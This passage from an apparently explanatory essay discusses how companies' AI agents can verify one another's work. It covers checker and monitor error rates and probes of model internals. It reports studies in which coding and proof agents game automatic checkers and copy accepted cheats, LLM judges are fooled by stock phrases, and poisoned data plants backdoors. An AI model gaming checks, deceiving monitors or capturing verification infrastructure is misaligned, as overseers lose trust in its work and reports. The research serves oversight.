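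### Checking the delivered work again

Even the right model can write bad code, so B's agent may prefer to check the code directly. How much it learns depends on the checker. Formal mathematics allows nearly conclusive checks. In *OEIS Open* (2026), AI agents write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Each proof is compiled in a clean environment separate from the agents' own, and a program confirms that it proves exactly the intended statement from the standard axioms. Users still have to trust Lean's core, the checking program and the isolation between the two environments.

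Most tasks have no such exact specification, and checkers make many more mistakes on them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of automatic graders, cites a test in which a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on a set of math problems. A specialized grader accepted 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

*Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a model's outputs for signs that hidden instructions have hijacked the model. An early version raised false alarms 92% of the time under realistic conditions. A better version reduced this to 30% and still caught all the strong attacks, but it caught only 60% of attacks in which the model followed the hidden instructions without leaving a trace in its output.

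The table shows what the two companies' agents could average if their shared test had these error rates and they punished each other after every failure.

| Checker | False alarms (p) | Detection (q) | q/p | Best average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, math answers | 16.2% | 66.4% | 4.1 | 2.35 |
| Specialized grader, math answers | 39.2% | 98.0% | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| Output monitor, strong attacks | 30% | 100% | 3.3 | 2.14 |
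| Output monitor, covert attacks | 30% | 60% | 2.0 | 1.00 |

In the last row, q/p is exactly 2, the point at which this kind of cooperation breaks down. Error rates for reviewing code may be quite different, but in this table false alarms quickly use up the gains from cooperation.

Combining checkers can help. If two independent checkers had the error rates in the first row and the agents punished only when both rejected the work, p would fall to 2.6% and q to 44%. The average payoff would rise to 2.87, because a double rejection is much stronger evidence than a single one. This improvement depends on the checkers making different mistakes. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that when one copy of a model starts to misbehave, other copies are likely to follow, and recommends using monitors from a different model family.

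The opposite rule, under which a single rejection is enough to reject the work, can cause many false alarms. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Viva La Vida*, studied a system that accepted a mathematical proof only if three models approved it. In 10 of 12 checks, one of the models returned an error or an unreadable answer, which the system counted as a rejection. Even a perfect proof would have failed those checks, so the false-alarm rate was at least 83%. Relying on one model would also have been unsafe, since one of them approved three supposed solutions to an open problem that another rejected.

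If the companies run a check once and share the result, they get a public signal, but if each relies on its own language-model reviewer, their signals are private.

### Looking inside the model

A company could also try to read an agent's intentions from its model's internal activity. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) did something similar in experiments on cheating among coding agents. Each programming problem had one faulty test that correct code failed. The agents had instructions to report any problem they couldn't solve and not to write code just to satisfy the tests.

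Vaid trained a probe on one small open model. The probe is a simple formula that uses the model's internal activity to detect whether the model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed), agents averaged 0.49 after seeing a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label. The margins of error overlap, and averages over many agents don't show whether a probe could identify one careless agent.

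B's agent would also need access to the internals of A's model, which a competitor is unlikely to grant. An inspector working for both companies could read the internals instead, but B's agent would then have to rely on the inspector's report.

### Why the same model can behave differently

Vaid's main experiments show that knowing which model an agent runs can reveal little about how it will behave. When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and the automatic check had accepted it, 94% of the agents who saw this cheated too. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases, so an attestation of the model would have been correct both times.

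For some models, knowing which model an agent runs on may make its behavior easier to predict. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But this is one kind of task, and the result doesn't show how the model would behave in a trade between competitors.

A's company could extend an attestation or a proof to its agent's prompt, tools and memory. B's agent could then verify what input A's model received and that the model produced the delivered code from it. To predict next week's behavior, B's agent would have to run the model on next week's inputs, much as programs simulate each other in program games. Some of those inputs don't exist yet, and others may include data about A's customers.

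A verified model can also have a hidden flaw, which a hash check won't detect because every copy of the flawed model has the expected hash. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which poisoned training data planted backdoors that survived later training and leaked confidential information more than 80% of the time.

### Detection without enforcement

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a case study of how 100 agents collaborated on mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* notes that the researchers had not set out to test whether the agents would cheat.

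*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026), a newspaper report on the study, describes agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro that had 71 problems to solve in Lean. They could use a public board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs. Their instructions required genuine proofs. But the automatic checker looked mainly at the form of a submission and, unlike the checker in *OEIS Open*, did not fully verify that it proved the intended statement.

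The agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one of them found a way to make hard problems trivial without the checker noticing. The accepted submissions went into the library, where other agents could study them. Within about 27 minutes, the trick had spread and the agents had used it on all 34 remaining problems. The first accepted submission closed a problem for good, so an agent that kept working on a genuine proof risked losing the problem to a cheater.

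| Group | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated | 9% |
| Followed the rules at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Reported or opposed the cheating | 24% |
| Did not notice | 62% |

The agents that objected outnumbered the cheaters. Nobody had told them to police the others, yet they examined suspicious proofs, warned other agents, filed bug reports and proposed better checks. Some stopped working in protest. But they couldn't remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalize a cheater, and nobody was reading the bug reports as they came in.

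Even if agents detect every defection and raise no false alarms, joint punishment must take away at least T − R, the gain from defecting, to deter it. With the payoffs here, that is 2 points. The DeepMind cheaters lost nothing when others caught them, so better detection would not have deterred them. A boycott didn't hurt them either, because they needed only the checker's approval to get credit. B's agent is in a stronger position because it can respond to careless code with careless tests.

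According to the Indian Express article *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, researchers propose graduated sanctions and rules that the agents choose collectively. They also advise against cutting off communication, because agents might then set up channels that nobody monitors.

Vaid's results suggest that the timing of a warning matters too. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated afterward.

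The record of a rejected cheat may have given these language models an example to copy, even though punishing a defection should discourage others. Companies that share a log of violations might therefore do better to name the offender and the penalty without showing how the cheat worked. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the cheating from spreading.

### Attacks on the verification layer

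The DeepMind agents defeated a checker by studying what it accepted. Language models that act as judges can be even easier to fool. *Checking the Checkers* cites experiments in which single symbols or stock opening phrases raised Llama-3-70B's average rate of false approvals to 80.6%. GPT-4o's was 14.6%. These models are old, but a checker's error rate on honest work can still understate how often it errs when agents try to fool it. If a checker approves 80.6% of careless work, and so catches 19.4%, agents can sustain cooperation by joint punishment only if it rejects fewer than 9.7% of careful deliveries.

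Karvonen and colleagues found a similar weakness in a simpler check, which measures how likely the promised model would have been to write the text. By adjusting how much randomness a compressed model used, they made the check little better than guessing. Token-DiFR still worked, because the shared seed leaves a cheater much less room to make such adjustments.

Reid and colleagues warn that agents may attack or capture the infrastructure that is supposed to verify them. An agent with many false identities can give itself a good reputation. An agent that already has a good reputation attracts more business, and so more ratings, whatever the quality of its work. Agents can also write the tools that others rely on. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. They describe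 the capture of whole systems as a theoretical possibility that nobody has yet observed on a large scale.

The suggested defenses include linking every agent to a verified person or company, and having publishers sign their tools so that agents can check where a tool came from. A signature doesn't show that a checking tool works, but the two companies could test that by planting mistakes for it to catch, as they could with a checking agent.
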